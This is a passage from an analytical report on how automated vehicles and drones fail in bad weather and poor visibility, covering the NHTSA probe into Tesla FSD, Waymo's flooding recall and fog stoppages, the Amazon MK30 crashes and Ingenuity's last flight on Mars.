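#### Why nine is probably too low

Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during part of the period. Crashes in fog or glare can be counted as such only if a person or software recorded those conditions. According to *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA also opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting after finding numerous reports that arrived several months or more after the crash.

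The agency's definition is otherwise fairly broad. It includes any reduced-visibility crash if FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds beforehand, so a crash still counts if the driver takes the wheel at the last moment.

Whether nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles is a low number depends on how many miles those vehicles drove with FSD on in glare, fog or dust. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, but not for a breakdown by weather or light. Those figures could give an overall crash rate for FSD, but they could not show whether it crashes more often in fog than in clear air, or how it compares with human drivers in the same fog.

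### The update and the softer alert

Tesla reported the Arizona crash on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. NHTSA gives both dates but does not claim that one event led to the other.

Tesla later judged that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes had it been on the cars at the time. By that estimate, the other six would probably have happened in the same way. Even in the three, the update might only have alerted the driver a second earlier or lowered the speed at impact. The estimate is hard to assess without the analysis behind it, because Tesla has reasons to estimate high or low. A high number would make the update look effective but would also suggest that the original system was inadequate.

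In March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had received it. The agency does not consider the matter settled by the update, because the available crash data raised concerns about the system "both as originally deployed and later updated".

The July letter refers to a "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and a "Vision Failsafe Ranker", apparently an older and a newer version of the software that judges the images. NHTSA asked for the size of each one's training set, the number of examples showing fog, glare or dust, and the threshold at which it reacts, so both seem to be classifiers trained on example images. If few of those examples showed dust, the failsafe itself could suffer from distribution shift and miss dust that had impaired the main system.

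In a 2024 update, Tesla also changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked why, and what testing Tesla did on drivers' ability to recognise when they need to take over. One possible reason is that drivers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often, so a quieter alert for mild cases may help them take the loud one seriously. But a driver looking away from the screen will miss a silent yellow message, and inattentive drivers are the ones who most need a warning that the cameras are failing.

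### "Radar Saves Us"

NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. According to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, the agency must complete this step before it can seek a recall. The analysis covers the original and updated software, as well as six more recent incidents that may be related.

On 2 July NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests. The fourth concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had handed over during the preliminary evaluation. The agency asked for the internal messages about it, the technical reports and test records behind it, and an explanation of how it relates to any design changes affecting the alleged defect.

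The document's contents are not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* argues that it almost certainly contains Tesla's own analysis of situations that radar detects and cameras miss. If so, it could help show that the company knew of the weakness before the crashes. But Electrek's claim is a guess from the document's title, which could also fit an engineer's argument that colleagues later rebutted, or an account of a single incident.

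NHTSA has the document, so its description is better evidence than the title. The agency wrote that the document appears "particularly relevant" to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras alone. This suggests that somebody at Tesla had considered those limits in writing, but it does not show when, or what they concluded.

Other requests cover FSD's detection range in fog, smoke and glare, and the time between a loss of visibility and an alert. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla plans to file a recall for each relevant change to the system and, if not, what its technical or legal reasons are. If Tesla doesn't answer fully, it can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million.

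Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. A week earlier, the company asked for six more weeks to answer eight of the requests, and the agency agreed the next day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The eight include the "Radar Saves Us" material, the detailed records of each crash, and Tesla's tests and modifications relating to the alleged defect. The explanation for the softer alert was not among them, so it was still due on 12 August.

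The new deadline was 23 September 2026. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall or closed the case since then. Much of Tesla's response may never become public. During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla asked to keep its answers confidential, arguing that they explain in detail what FSD can do in reduced visibility and that releasing them would substantially harm its competitive position.

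### Tesla's position

Tesla has said little publicly about the investigation and gave Reuters no immediate comment when NHTSA upgraded it. The company's position has to be inferred from its manuals, its filings and remarks by its chief executive, Elon Musk.

#### Supervision and publicity

Tesla's main defence is likely to be that FSD requires supervision. The company states this in its owner's manuals and has told the agency the same in briefings, according to Krisher's Associated Press report, *US agency says Tesla’s public statements imply that its vehicles can drive*. On this view, a driver who fails to intervene in fog has misused the car.

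NHTSA had already asked Tesla in May 2024 to "revisit its communications", because the company's public statements implied that its cars could drive themselves. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA lists 15 such statements and asks whether each is accurate. Tesla had posted that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", replying to a claim that it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A reader would more naturally take both statements to mean that the system drives safely in such conditions, although they are literally compatible with the crashes, in which it did carry on driving.

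Tesla also maintains that FSD is far safer than human driving. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and called the analysis behind that claim weak and misleading. Even if the analysis were sound, a system could have an excellent overall record and a poor one in fog, because most driving takes place in reasonable visibility.

#### Direct photon counting

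On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla described what it calls "direct photon counting" as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation glare causes in its cameras.

If Tesla means that its software now works from the pixels' raw values, it could use detail in very bright or very dark areas that is lost when those values are turned into a picture. That would be an improvement, but raw values contain no detail from a saturated pixel, so "eliminates" seems too strong even for glare. The method also wouldn't do much about fog or dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the lens.

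NHTSA evidently did not have enough information to judge the claim. In July 2026, more than a year after the earnings call, it was still asking for a technical description of the feature and the hardware and software versions that have it. It also asked for the test results and Tesla's assessment of whether the feature would have improved detection in each crash. The extension gave Tesla until late September to provide the test results.

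#### The case against radar

Musk has defended the removal of radar on safety grounds. In private messages that Electrek published, he argued that cameras had become so good that radar "actually reduces signal/noise", and that cameras alone would be safer than cameras and ordinary radar together. He conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed at the time. Tesla engineers had reportedly tried to dissuade him, warning that cars could crash when rain or sun blinded the cameras.

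Musk's argument has some merit. Ordinary radar measures height poorly, so its echo from a bridge or an overhead sign can resemble the echo from a stopped car. Software that relies on the radar may brake when nothing is in the way, but ignoring the radar removes most of the benefit of having it. Adding a poor sensor to a good one can also worsen the results, but in the *RAF* tests described earlier the poor sensor was a covered camera, which is closer to a Tesla facing the sun than to the situation Musk had in mind. Electrek also points out that high-resolution radar is now widely available, which removes his stated reason for leaving radar out of new cars.

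The defence that a human is supervising will matter less as Tesla moves into driverless taxis, and better alerts will not help when nobody is at the wheel. In May 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla how the taxis it planned for Austin would react to reduced visibility, according to Sowetan's *US agency asks Tesla to answer questions on Texas robotaxi plan* (2025).

### Braking for nothing

Tesla could make FSD slow down whenever an image looks washed out, but the cars would then also brake on many clear roads. NHTSA has also investigated this kind of error, opening a case in 2022 on unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency closed the case on 2 July 2026, the date of the "Radar Saves Us" letter, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers.

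If Tesla raised the software's threshold for braking so that cars would not brake for shadows or patches of mist, the cars might also react later to a real obstacle in fog. NHTSA has asked Tesla to identify every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and any increase in missed detections that followed. If the cars missed more vehicles after such a change, that would mean some of the danger came from an attempt to make the ride more comfortable.

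Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that uses radar as well as cameras, faced the same trade-off in the dark. NHTSA began investigating it in April 2024, after two fatal crashes in which Mustang Mach-E cars with BlueCruise engaged hit stationary vehicles on highways at night. When the agency upgraded the investigation in January 2025, it noted that poor lighting could limit the system's performance. It also noted that Ford had designed the system not to respond to stationary objects at high speed, to avoid false braking. Even a clear radar echo from a stopped car therefore doesn't help the driver if the software discards it.

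## What happened when driverless taxis met floods, fog and snow?

A driverless taxi has no supervisor to correct a bad response, so its software must judge whether a road is safe to use. Waymo's software misjudged a road in San Antonio, Texas, on 20 April 2026, about two months after the company launched its service there. Waymo then recalled the software, and the recall file shows how weather can cause a Level 4 system to fail even when its sensors have detected the danger.

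### The car in Salado Creek

An empty Waymo in San Antonio slowed down but then drove into a flooded road, and the water carried it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). GovTech reports that recovering the car took most of a day and that the city's park police had to let Waymo onto a trail beside the creek.

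Waymo told NHTSA in its recall report that, on higher-speed roads, the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross. The failure was therefore in the car's decision to keep going. Waymo does not suggest that the car lacked room to stop, which at 40 mph on a wet road takes about 60 m, assuming a one-second delay and braking at 4 m/s².

Slowing down helps in fog or on a wet road, but it gives little protection in deep water, where a car can float at any speed. A car floats once it displaces its own weight in water. For a 2.2-tonne car with an underside of 8 m², that happens when the water rises about 28 cm above the underside, or less than half a metre above the road. A current can push the car sideways in shallower water, as the tyres lose their grip. The car's safety therefore depends on a few tens of centimetres of depth, which cameras and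 lidar cannot detect through muddy water.

The software therefore has to act on a probability. If, for example, entering deep water is 50 times as bad as stopping in the road, the car should stop whenever the chance that the water is too deep is above 1 in 50, or 2%. On a fast road, stopping is more dangerous because the vehicle behind may not stop in time. If that makes stopping five times as bad, the threshold rises to 10%. A trade-off like this could explain why the defect concerns only higher-speed roads, but Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank.

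Waymo had earlier warnings. About two weeks before, another empty Waymo had become stranded in floodwater elsewhere in San Antonio, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Waymo to resume service in San Antonio after two flooding incidents*. GovTech reports that cars with passengers had also got stuck in floodwater in Phoenix, including during a storm the previous September. The chronology in the recall report starts on 20 April and omits these incidents. They may have happened on slower roads or in water that the cars never detected, and so fall outside Waymo's definition of the defect.

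### The recall and the interim remedy

The recall covers Waymo's whole driverless fleet, which had 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation automated driving systems produced between March 2022 and 20 April 2026. Waymo estimated that every system had the defect. A recall under US law requires the manufacturer to remedy a defect, but doesn't necessarily take vehicles off the road. Waymo owns all the cars and applied an interim remedy to them on the day of the flood. Its Safety Board decided on the recall four days later.

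As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the cars' operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from higher-speed roads at times and places with an elevated risk of flooding. These measures made a car less likely to reach a flood, but did not change what it would do if it reached one. They also depended on Waymo predicting the flood.

On 11 May, NHTSA acknowledged the recall in a letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), and told Waymo that it still had to describe the actual remedy in an amended report. Waymo told TTNews that it was working on additional software safeguards.

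### Atlanta, 20 May

The interim remedy failed its first well-documented test a month after the San Antonio flood, when an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road in Atlanta during a sudden storm on 20 May and got stuck. Waymo said the flooding came before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood alert. The company told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that its weather monitoring used other inputs besides these alerts, but if so, those did not prevent the stranding either.

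Waymo said that only one car needed recovery and that the storm had "temporarily waylaid" a handful of others. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, was in one of those. What would normally have been a 20-minute commute took her two and a half hours, and the car got stuck three times:

- It tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church car park, where a remote agent had to reverse it out.
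- About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, jerked and stopped, and got itself out after five to ten minutes.
- Under a bridge, it took the right-hand lane, where the water was deeper, while cars in the left lane got through more easily. An agent had to reverse it again.

If Knudsen judged the speed correctly, the second incident looks more like a perception failure than the San Antonio case does, because a car that had detected the water should at least have slowed down. The first incident happened in a car park, not on a higher-speed road. The recall's definition of the defect therefore seems too narrow to cover everything that went wrong that afternoon.

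Human drivers also had trouble. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that heavy rain and clogged drains submerged several vehicles on the Downtown Connector, the city's main motorway. An experienced driver might also have got into difficulty, but probably not three times in one trip.

The newspaper asked Waymo how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main, but Waymo did not answer. Weather restrictions would not help in that case, so the car would have to recognise the water and stop.

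### The five-city pause and the return to San Antonio

On 21 May Waymo said that it had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. It had already stopped service in San Antonio, the fifth city, in late April. Service continued in more than half of the 11 cities where Waymo had been carrying paying passengers.

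The recall file shows that Waymo decided on the recall almost four weeks before the Atlanta flood, and that the remedy did not require it to withdraw the cars. CultureMap (2026) reported instead that Waymo reacted to the Atlanta stranding by pulling all 3,791 of its vehicles nationwide, then reintroduced them over the summer in less flood-prone markets such as Phoenix and Los Angeles. The claim about reintroduction may come from Waymo's suspension of freeway trips, also on 21 May, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, San Francisco and Miami because of problems with construction zones. Its cars kept running on ordinary streets in those cities.

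In April Waymo said it would resume service in San Antonio "soon", but it took almost five months. Karlis (2026), in *Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers*, reported the return on 17 September, after the cars had driven there without customers for a few weeks. According to CultureMap, Waymo had adjusted its alerts to respond faster to heavy rain and updated the software to detect floodwater better and reroute the car.

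The software update is the part that could correct the original defect, because it changes how the car responds to water. It may be the final remedy or a step towards it. Waymo does not appear to have published the amended recall report that NHTSA required, and CultureMap gives no test results, so it is unclear how deep the water or how high the software's confidence must be before a car now stops.

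### San Francisco, November 2026

During a storm on 18 November, after the fleet had been updated, a Waymo stopped at about 10:20 a.m. on Oak Street in San Francisco, in front of water spouting from manholes. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that it blocked one of the few passable lanes. The witness who filmed it said this was the shallowest of the flooded lanes.

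The San Antonio car drove on when it should have stopped, whereas the Oak Street car stopped where other vehicles could apparently get through. One would expect the second error to become more common if Waymo had made its cars more cautious around water. It is much less dangerous, but a stationary car in the only usable lane can hold up an ambulance. One incident does not prove that the update caused the change, especially as the software may have responded to the jet of water and not to the depth of the water on the road.

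A passenger elsewhere in the city posted that his Waymo had pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half, and that he could no longer reach support. He suspected that too many people were calling at once. That is plausible, and it points to a weakness in relying on remote help, since many cars need an agent at the same time during a storm.

Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, then paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) in The Machine Record, a register compiled from press reports. The register also lists a second car, disabled at another junction. Human drivers were also in danger, and firefighters rescued two people from cars in floodwater that morning.

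Waymo stopped earlier for the next storm, agreeing to suspend service in San Francisco ahead of heavy rain and unusually high "king tides" (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). The pause began at 4 a.m. on 23 November and had no announced end (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*).

Pausing service protects passengers and keeps stalled cars off the streets, but it makes the service hard to depend on. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, approved of the May pause as a short-term measure, but told Bloomberg that in the long term "you can't have a robotaxi service that can't function in inclement weather". He expected Waymo to need more data on floods, probably from a lot of driving with a human at the wheel or supervising.

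### Fog in San Francisco

The best-known fog case dates from 11 April 2023, when five Waymos stopped shortly before 6 a.m. on San Aleso Avenue, a residential street in San Francisco. Other drivers had to steer around them, and one car was reportedly straddling the centre line, according to Autobody News' *Self-Driving Fleet Causes Traffic Disruption on Foggy Morning in SF*. In a statement added to Jalopnik's *Waymo Cars Don't Work In Heavy Fog* (2023), Waymo said the cars had met very dense fog and "determined they should pull over temporarily". Reuters' *Waymo vehicles pull over in California due to fog* (2023) reports that the cars left as the fog began to clear and that Waymo promised software updates.

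Unlike the Teslas in NHTSA's investigation, these cars responded to the loss of visibility. However, they stopped unsafely, because a car across the centre line of a foggy street is not in a minimal risk condition.

The cars may also not have needed to stop. At 25 mph, with a one-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 20 m to stop. By the fog formula given earlier, when visibility is 50 m, an object 20 m away keeps about 30% of its contrast, and a lidar return from it keeps about 9% of its strength. A slow-moving car might therefore have been able to keep driving, as the human drivers did. But visibility on that street may have been below 50 m, and water on the sensors could have made detection harder.

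The five cars that stopped together also show how a fleet differs from ordinary traffic. Human drivers differ in how much fog they will drive through, so fog stops a few of them and slows the rest. Cars with the same software and thresholds are likely to stop at the same point, and each stopped car makes it harder for the others to leave the street.

The table sorts the cases by the kinds of failure defined at the start. The classification is uncertain for every case except the San Antonio car that entered the creek, because the operator has not published what the software detected.

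| Date | Place and condition | Response | Likely kind of failure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April 2023 | San Francisco, dense fog | Five cars stopped in a residential street | Decision (where to stop) | Autobody News |
| September 2025 | Phoenix, floodwater | Cars with passengers got stuck | Unclear | GovTech |
| Early April 2026 | San Antonio, floodwater | An empty car became stranded | Unclear | Off the Kuff |
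| 20 April 2026 | San Antonio, floodwater | An empty car slowed and drove in | Decision | NHTSA |
| 20 May 2026 | Atlanta, flash flood | A car with a passenger drove in at normal speed | Perception, if the passenger's account is right | AJC |
| 18 November 2026 | San Francisco, flooded street | A car stopped in a passable lane | Decision, or a misjudgement of depth | Barmann |

### The Wuhan stoppage

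The most prominent Chinese case does not belong in the table because no authority attributed it to the weather. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped in Wuhan, some of them in fast-moving traffic. After a preliminary investigation, police attributed this to a "system malfunction", according to AP's *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*. One passenger said customer service had blamed a network fault.

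The service partly reopened in August, mainly in suburban districts. By early September Baidu's taxi business had not published the detailed cause, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), although city officials had promised in April to make the findings public. If an operator can leave such a large stoppage unexplained for five months, a single car that stops in fog or on a wet road in China may well leave no public record. The shortage of documented Chinese cases is therefore poor evidence that the cars handle bad weather well.

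### Claims about snow and heavy rain

There is also little public evidence on driverless taxis in snow, partly because companies have run most of their services in warm climates, but they are now expanding to colder cities. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo began opening its Denver service to the public in September 2026. WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) reports that Waymo and Tesla are also bringing their taxis to Detroit, where winter could be one of the industry's hardest tests. Waymo's taxis will use cameras, radar and lidar there, while Tesla's will use only cameras.

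A car that perceives its surroundings correctly can still crash in snow, because snow lengthens the stopping distance. A car at 25 mph that stops within 20 m on a dry road needs about 43 m on packed snow, if the tyres allow braking at only 2 m/s², and about 74 m on ice at 1 m/s². The software has to recognise the surface before it needs to brake, because if it detects ice only when the wheels slip, the car may already be too close to the one ahead.

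Waymo writes in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that its system can tell snow, slush, ice and normal road apart, and that it slows down and adjusts braking when it detects less grip. Heating elements and an automatic cleaning system keep the sensors clear. Each car also gathers weather data that it can share with the local fleet, which could in principle warn other cars about a flooded street. Knudsen's experience in Atlanta suggests that this sharing, if it covered floodwater, did not work well enough in a fast-moving storm.

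Waymo supports its claims about snow with "tens of thousands of miles" of driving in snowy conditions, closed-course tests and simulation. It gives no results, such as how often the system misjudged the surface or a human had to take over. The snow mileage is also small, at most a thousandth of the more than 100 million fully autonomous miles Waymo had driven in all conditions by then.

A statistical rule of thumb says that if a fleet drives n miles without a crash, one can be 95% confident only that its crash rate is below about 3/n per mile. Driving 50,000 miles without a crash would therefore show only that the fleet crashes less than once every 17,000 miles or so, a little more than a typical American drives in a year. Waymo has presumably added many snowy miles since October 2025, and tests on a closed course can cover dangerous manoeuvres that ordinary driving rarely produces. Still,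 the published evidence shows that the company has prepared for snow but doesn't establish how safely its cars drive in it.

The same article stated that the system "successfully navigates rain, fog, sandstorms, and freezing temperatures". Waymo published it about a month after the Phoenix storm and six months before San Antonio. Neither this list nor the weather entry in Waymo's Californian design domain includes the water that rain leaves on the road.

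## What happened when drones met rain, dust, wind and featureless ground?

A drone that can no longer see well has to keep flying until it reaches a safe place to land, whereas a car can slow down and stop. To land, the drone needs accurate estimates of its height and its speed over the ground. An error in one of these estimates led two Amazon delivery drones in Oregon and a NASA helicopter on Mars to crash.

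### The two crashes in Oregon

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 drones switched off their motors in mid-air at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. The MK30 takes off vertically on six propellers, cruises on wings and weighs up to 83 pounds (38 kg), according to DroneXL (2026). It takes off, flies and lands without a pilot at the controls.

The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation carried by Claims Journal as *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). Shortly before 10 a.m., the first MK30 drone dropped a package at a dummy house, flew back to its landing pad and began to land. At 217 feet (66 m), it cut the power to all six propellers. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet (56 m), over the taxiway. Ignoring air resistance, a fall from 66 m takes less than four seconds and ends at about 36 m/s (80 mph), so there was hardly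 time to notice the error and restart the motors.

False lidar readings led the software on Amazon delivery drones to register a landing and stop the propellers, according to documents Bloomberg reviewed from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates aviation accidents. A software update had made rain more likely to confuse the sensors, and DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) adds that the update had made them more sensitive.

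Higher sensitivity could have this effect through the threshold trade-off described earlier. When a surface fills the laser beam, the light that returns to the sensor weakens with the square of the distance, so the sensor receives only about 1/17,000 as much light from the ground at 66 m as it would at half a metre. A few droplets just below the sensor can therefore match the ground's signal even if they reflect very little. If the software accepts weaker signals and uses the nearest one, it will measure a height of almost zero. Amazon has not confirmed this explanation.

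Rain could have caused only the false altitude reading. The drone's design let the software respond by stopping the motors, which cannot be undone at 66 m. Comparing each reading with earlier ones could have exposed the error, because a drone cannot descend 66 m in a moment. A barometer could have exposed it too, since air pressure differs measurably between the ground and 66 m. Amazon declined to tell Bloomberg how the drone's altitude sensing works, so it is unclear which checks the software made and why they failed.

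### The evidence for rain

Sources disagree about whether it was raining. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. This contradicts Bloomberg's account, which also relied on NTSB documents.

The NTSB's formal finding does not settle whether rain contributed. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the record for one of the two crashes, which gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update" that led to a loss of engine power. In a statement to the New York Post, the NTSB also blamed an incorrect altitude reading from newly installed software. Neither account mentions rain. The record lists the weather as VMC (visual meteorological conditions), meaning that visibility and cloud height were good enough to fly by sight,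 as they often are in light rain.

According to GeekWire, however, Bloomberg had reported in January 2025 that Amazon itself traced the crashes to a software issue related to light rain. Many later accounts repeat this, but they add little because they draw on Bloomberg. One of them, OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), is an AI-generated entry in a public incident database that presents the link to rain as fact.

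Both accounts could be right if the rain was too light or too local for a weather station to record. The sensor windows could also still have been wet from earlier rain, which degraded lidar in the British outdoor measurements described earlier. The timing suggests that the crashes shared a cause, but not which one. The new software alone could explain both crashes if these were among the first flights after the update. If the drones had already flown many times with it, something in the surroundings had probably changed that morning, and a shower could have been that change.

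The update is therefore a well-established cause, but rain is only a possible trigger. The case qualifies for this report because Amazon reportedly cited the rain, but it is weaker evidence about weather than most retellings suggest.

### The removed landing switches

Amazon's previous drone, the MK27, could also detect a landing with squat switches, two metal prongs on its underside that the ground pushed in when the drone touched down. One of Bloomberg's sources said the navigation system confirmed a landing only if two of its three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. Amazon left the switches off the MK30.

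A simple calculation with invented figures shows how much such a vote can help. Suppose the lidar falsely indicates a landing on 1 flight in 1,000, each switch does so on 1 flight in 10,000, and the errors are independent. A system that relies on the lidar alone then registers a false landing on 1 flight in 1,000. With the two-out-of-three rule, the chance is roughly

2 · (1/1,000) · (1/10,000) + (1/10,000)² ≈ 1 in 5 million.

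The benefit depends on the errors being independent. Rain could cause a false lidar reading but would not trip the switches, because it does not push in a metal prong. A second lidar pointing down through the same rain would help much less, because droplets that caused an error in one would probably cause an error in the other.

Three people familiar with the crashes told Bloomberg that the switches might have prevented them. Amazon spokesperson Kate Kudrna called the reporting "misleading" and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. Kudrna also said that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than its predecessors, and that regulators had reviewed and validated the design.

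Amazon is right that the older drone was not necessarily safer overall. Switches can jam, and soft ground may not push them in, which could leave the propellers running after a landing. But the narrower claim about these two crashes seems convincing. Both switches would have been extended in mid-air, so under the rule Bloomberg's source described, they would have outvoted a false lidar reading two to one. Kudrna's reply, as reported, does not explain why that reasoning is wrong. The main reason for doubt is that only one person, who is anonymous, described the rule.

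It is unclear why Amazon removed the switches. Engineers often drop parts that seem redundant, to save weight and cost. One of Bloomberg's sources suggested that Amazon removed them because the delivery method had changed. Amazon designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' gardens, whereas the MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet, so it doesn't need to detect a landing there. But it still has to land at its base after every trip, and the first drone was doing that when its motors stopped.

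### What Amazon had tested

Amazon had advertised since October 2023 that the MK30 could fly in light rain. In an article published on 11 December 2024, five days before the crashes, Amazon said its engineers had prepared for this by submerging spinning motors in water and spraying the drone from different angles and at different pressures.

Those tests are a sensible way to check whether water stops a motor or gets into the electronics, but the motors in Pendleton worked until the software switched them off. Spraying a drone at close range may wet its sensors, but it does not test whether the lidar can measure the drone's height through 66 m of falling rain. The article does not mention a test of the altitude readings in rain. It reports more than 6,300 flights, but any flights made before the update could not show how the lidar would behave after it.

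According to the same article, redundant systems ensured that "no single point of failure can cause loss of control". A separate computer monitored the main flight controls and could hand over to a backup controller if it detected anything abnormal. But both controllers could make the same mistake if they received the same wrong height, and the monitor might not detect a motor shutdown as abnormal, because drones normally stop their motors after landing. After the crashes, Kudrna said that Amazon now used several sensor inputs so that an errant lidar reading could no longer cause an accident. This suggests that a single errant reading could cause one before, which is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier assurance.

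The MK30 also has an emergency procedure for unexpected weather and multiple system failures. FLYING reports that the drone switches to vertical flight and scans the area below for a clear place to land. That procedure can only help if the software detects a problem, and in Pendleton the software had registered a successful landing.

### Dust near Phoenix

Amazon kept delivering to customers for a month after the crashes, then paused the service on 17 January 2025. Amazon said it paused because it had discovered, during deliveries near Phoenix, Arizona, that dust could interfere with the drone's altitude sensor (Chain Store Age, *Amazon resumes drone deliveries*). This could have given the drone a wrong position relative to the ground, but Amazon said it had never led to "an actual safety issue" (NBC Connecticut, *Amazon resumes drone deliveries after two-month pause*).

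Amazon itself identified dust as the cause, so the evidence that dust misled the sensor is stronger than the evidence that rain did in Oregon. The consequences were milder, since Amazon reported no crash. The company has not published how often dust disturbed the readings or how large the errors were. An error of 6.5 feet would hardly matter while a drone was cruising at 200 feet, but it would be half the drone's altitude just before a package drop from 13 feet.

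On 12 March 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, approved Amazon's changes, including adjustments to the altitude-sensing systems. Deliveries resumed around the end of the month.

Amazon became firmer over time in denying that the December crashes led to the pause. In January it said that they were "not the primary reason", which left open the possibility that they were a secondary one. By April a spokesperson told Digital Commerce 360 (2025) that the pause was "unrelated to any test incidents". The two problems may well have been discovered separately, one in Oregon and one in Arizona. But both involved wrong height readings, and the changes the FAA approved dealt with how the drone measures height, so the crashes probably influenced the repair even if they did not prompt the pause.

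Amazon was not necessarily reckless to keep delivering for that month, because its delivery fleet may still have been using older software. FLYING reports that the drones crashed while Amazon was testing a software upgrade. If the fleet was using the older version, that version had its own weakness in dust.

### Later MK30 accidents

DroneXL argues that the MK30's later accidents form a pattern. Two drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other in October 2025. Another clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, that November, and one hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, in February 2026.

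These accidents raise doubts about how well the drone detects obstacles, but investigators have not attributed them to light or weather. According to FLYING's summary of the NTSB's preliminary reports, the first flight was planned at about 200 feet, and the crane's boom was about 300 feet high. A drone that failed to detect the boom could have hit it even in perfect weather.

### The same error without rain

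Another aircraft had registered a false landing five years before the MK30s did. On 4 June 2019, the Aurora PAV, an experimental aircraft with eight lift motors, was landing automatically during a test flight. Its autopilot detected ground contact from accelerations, using a threshold that engineers had set from earlier vibration measurements. The vibrations were stronger on this flight, so the autopilot switched to "ground" mode and slowed the rotors while the aircraft was still in the air. The NTSB gave the resulting loss of lift as the probable cause of the accident.

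Vibration is not an ordinary condition, but the accident helps to distinguish the role of rain from that of the design in the Amazon crashes. Vibration misled the sensor in one case and rain in the other, but in both the software reduced or cut the lift without confirming that the aircraft was on the ground. Making lidar more resistant to rain would remove one cause of false landing detection, whereas requiring independent confirmation would guard against several, including ones that engineers have not thought of.

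### Ingenuity's last flight

The best-studied case of a drone failing over featureless ground comes from Mars. NASA's small helicopter Ingenuity made its 72nd and last flight on 18 January 2024. It was supposed to make a short vertical hop, after an emergency landing had cut short its previous flight. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operated the helicopter, investigated the accident with the drone maker AeroVironment and announced the findings in December 2024.

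The helicopter Ingenuity could not use satellite navigation, because Mars has none. A camera pointing downwards photographed the ground, and software tracked recognisable features such as pebbles from one image to the next. The software calculated the helicopter's sideways speed from the movement of these features and the helicopter's height and tilt. Motion sensors filled in between images, but their errors add up. A one-degree error in the estimated tilt causes an error of about 0.065 m/s² in the estimated sideways acceleration in Martian gravity. After 12 seconds without a correction from the camera, the estimated speed is wrong by almost 0.8 m/s.

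On its last flight, Ingenuity climbed to 12 m, hovered and took pictures. It started to descend 19 seconds after take-off. At around 20 seconds, its navigation system could no longer find enough features to track because the ground below was steep, almost featureless ripples of sand. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was back on the surface and had stopped communicating.

The investigators considered several explanations possible. They thought it most likely that the navigation errors left Ingenuity moving sideways too fast when it touched down on the slope of a ripple. The impact would then have made it pitch and roll so abruptly that the loads on the spinning rotor blades exceeded their design limits, and all four snapped. NASA had at first suspected that the blades hit the ground. The investigators had no witnesses and could not examine the wreckage, so they reconstructed the final seconds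 from data sent during the flight and photographs taken afterwards. The loss of trackable features is better supported because it appears in the flight data.

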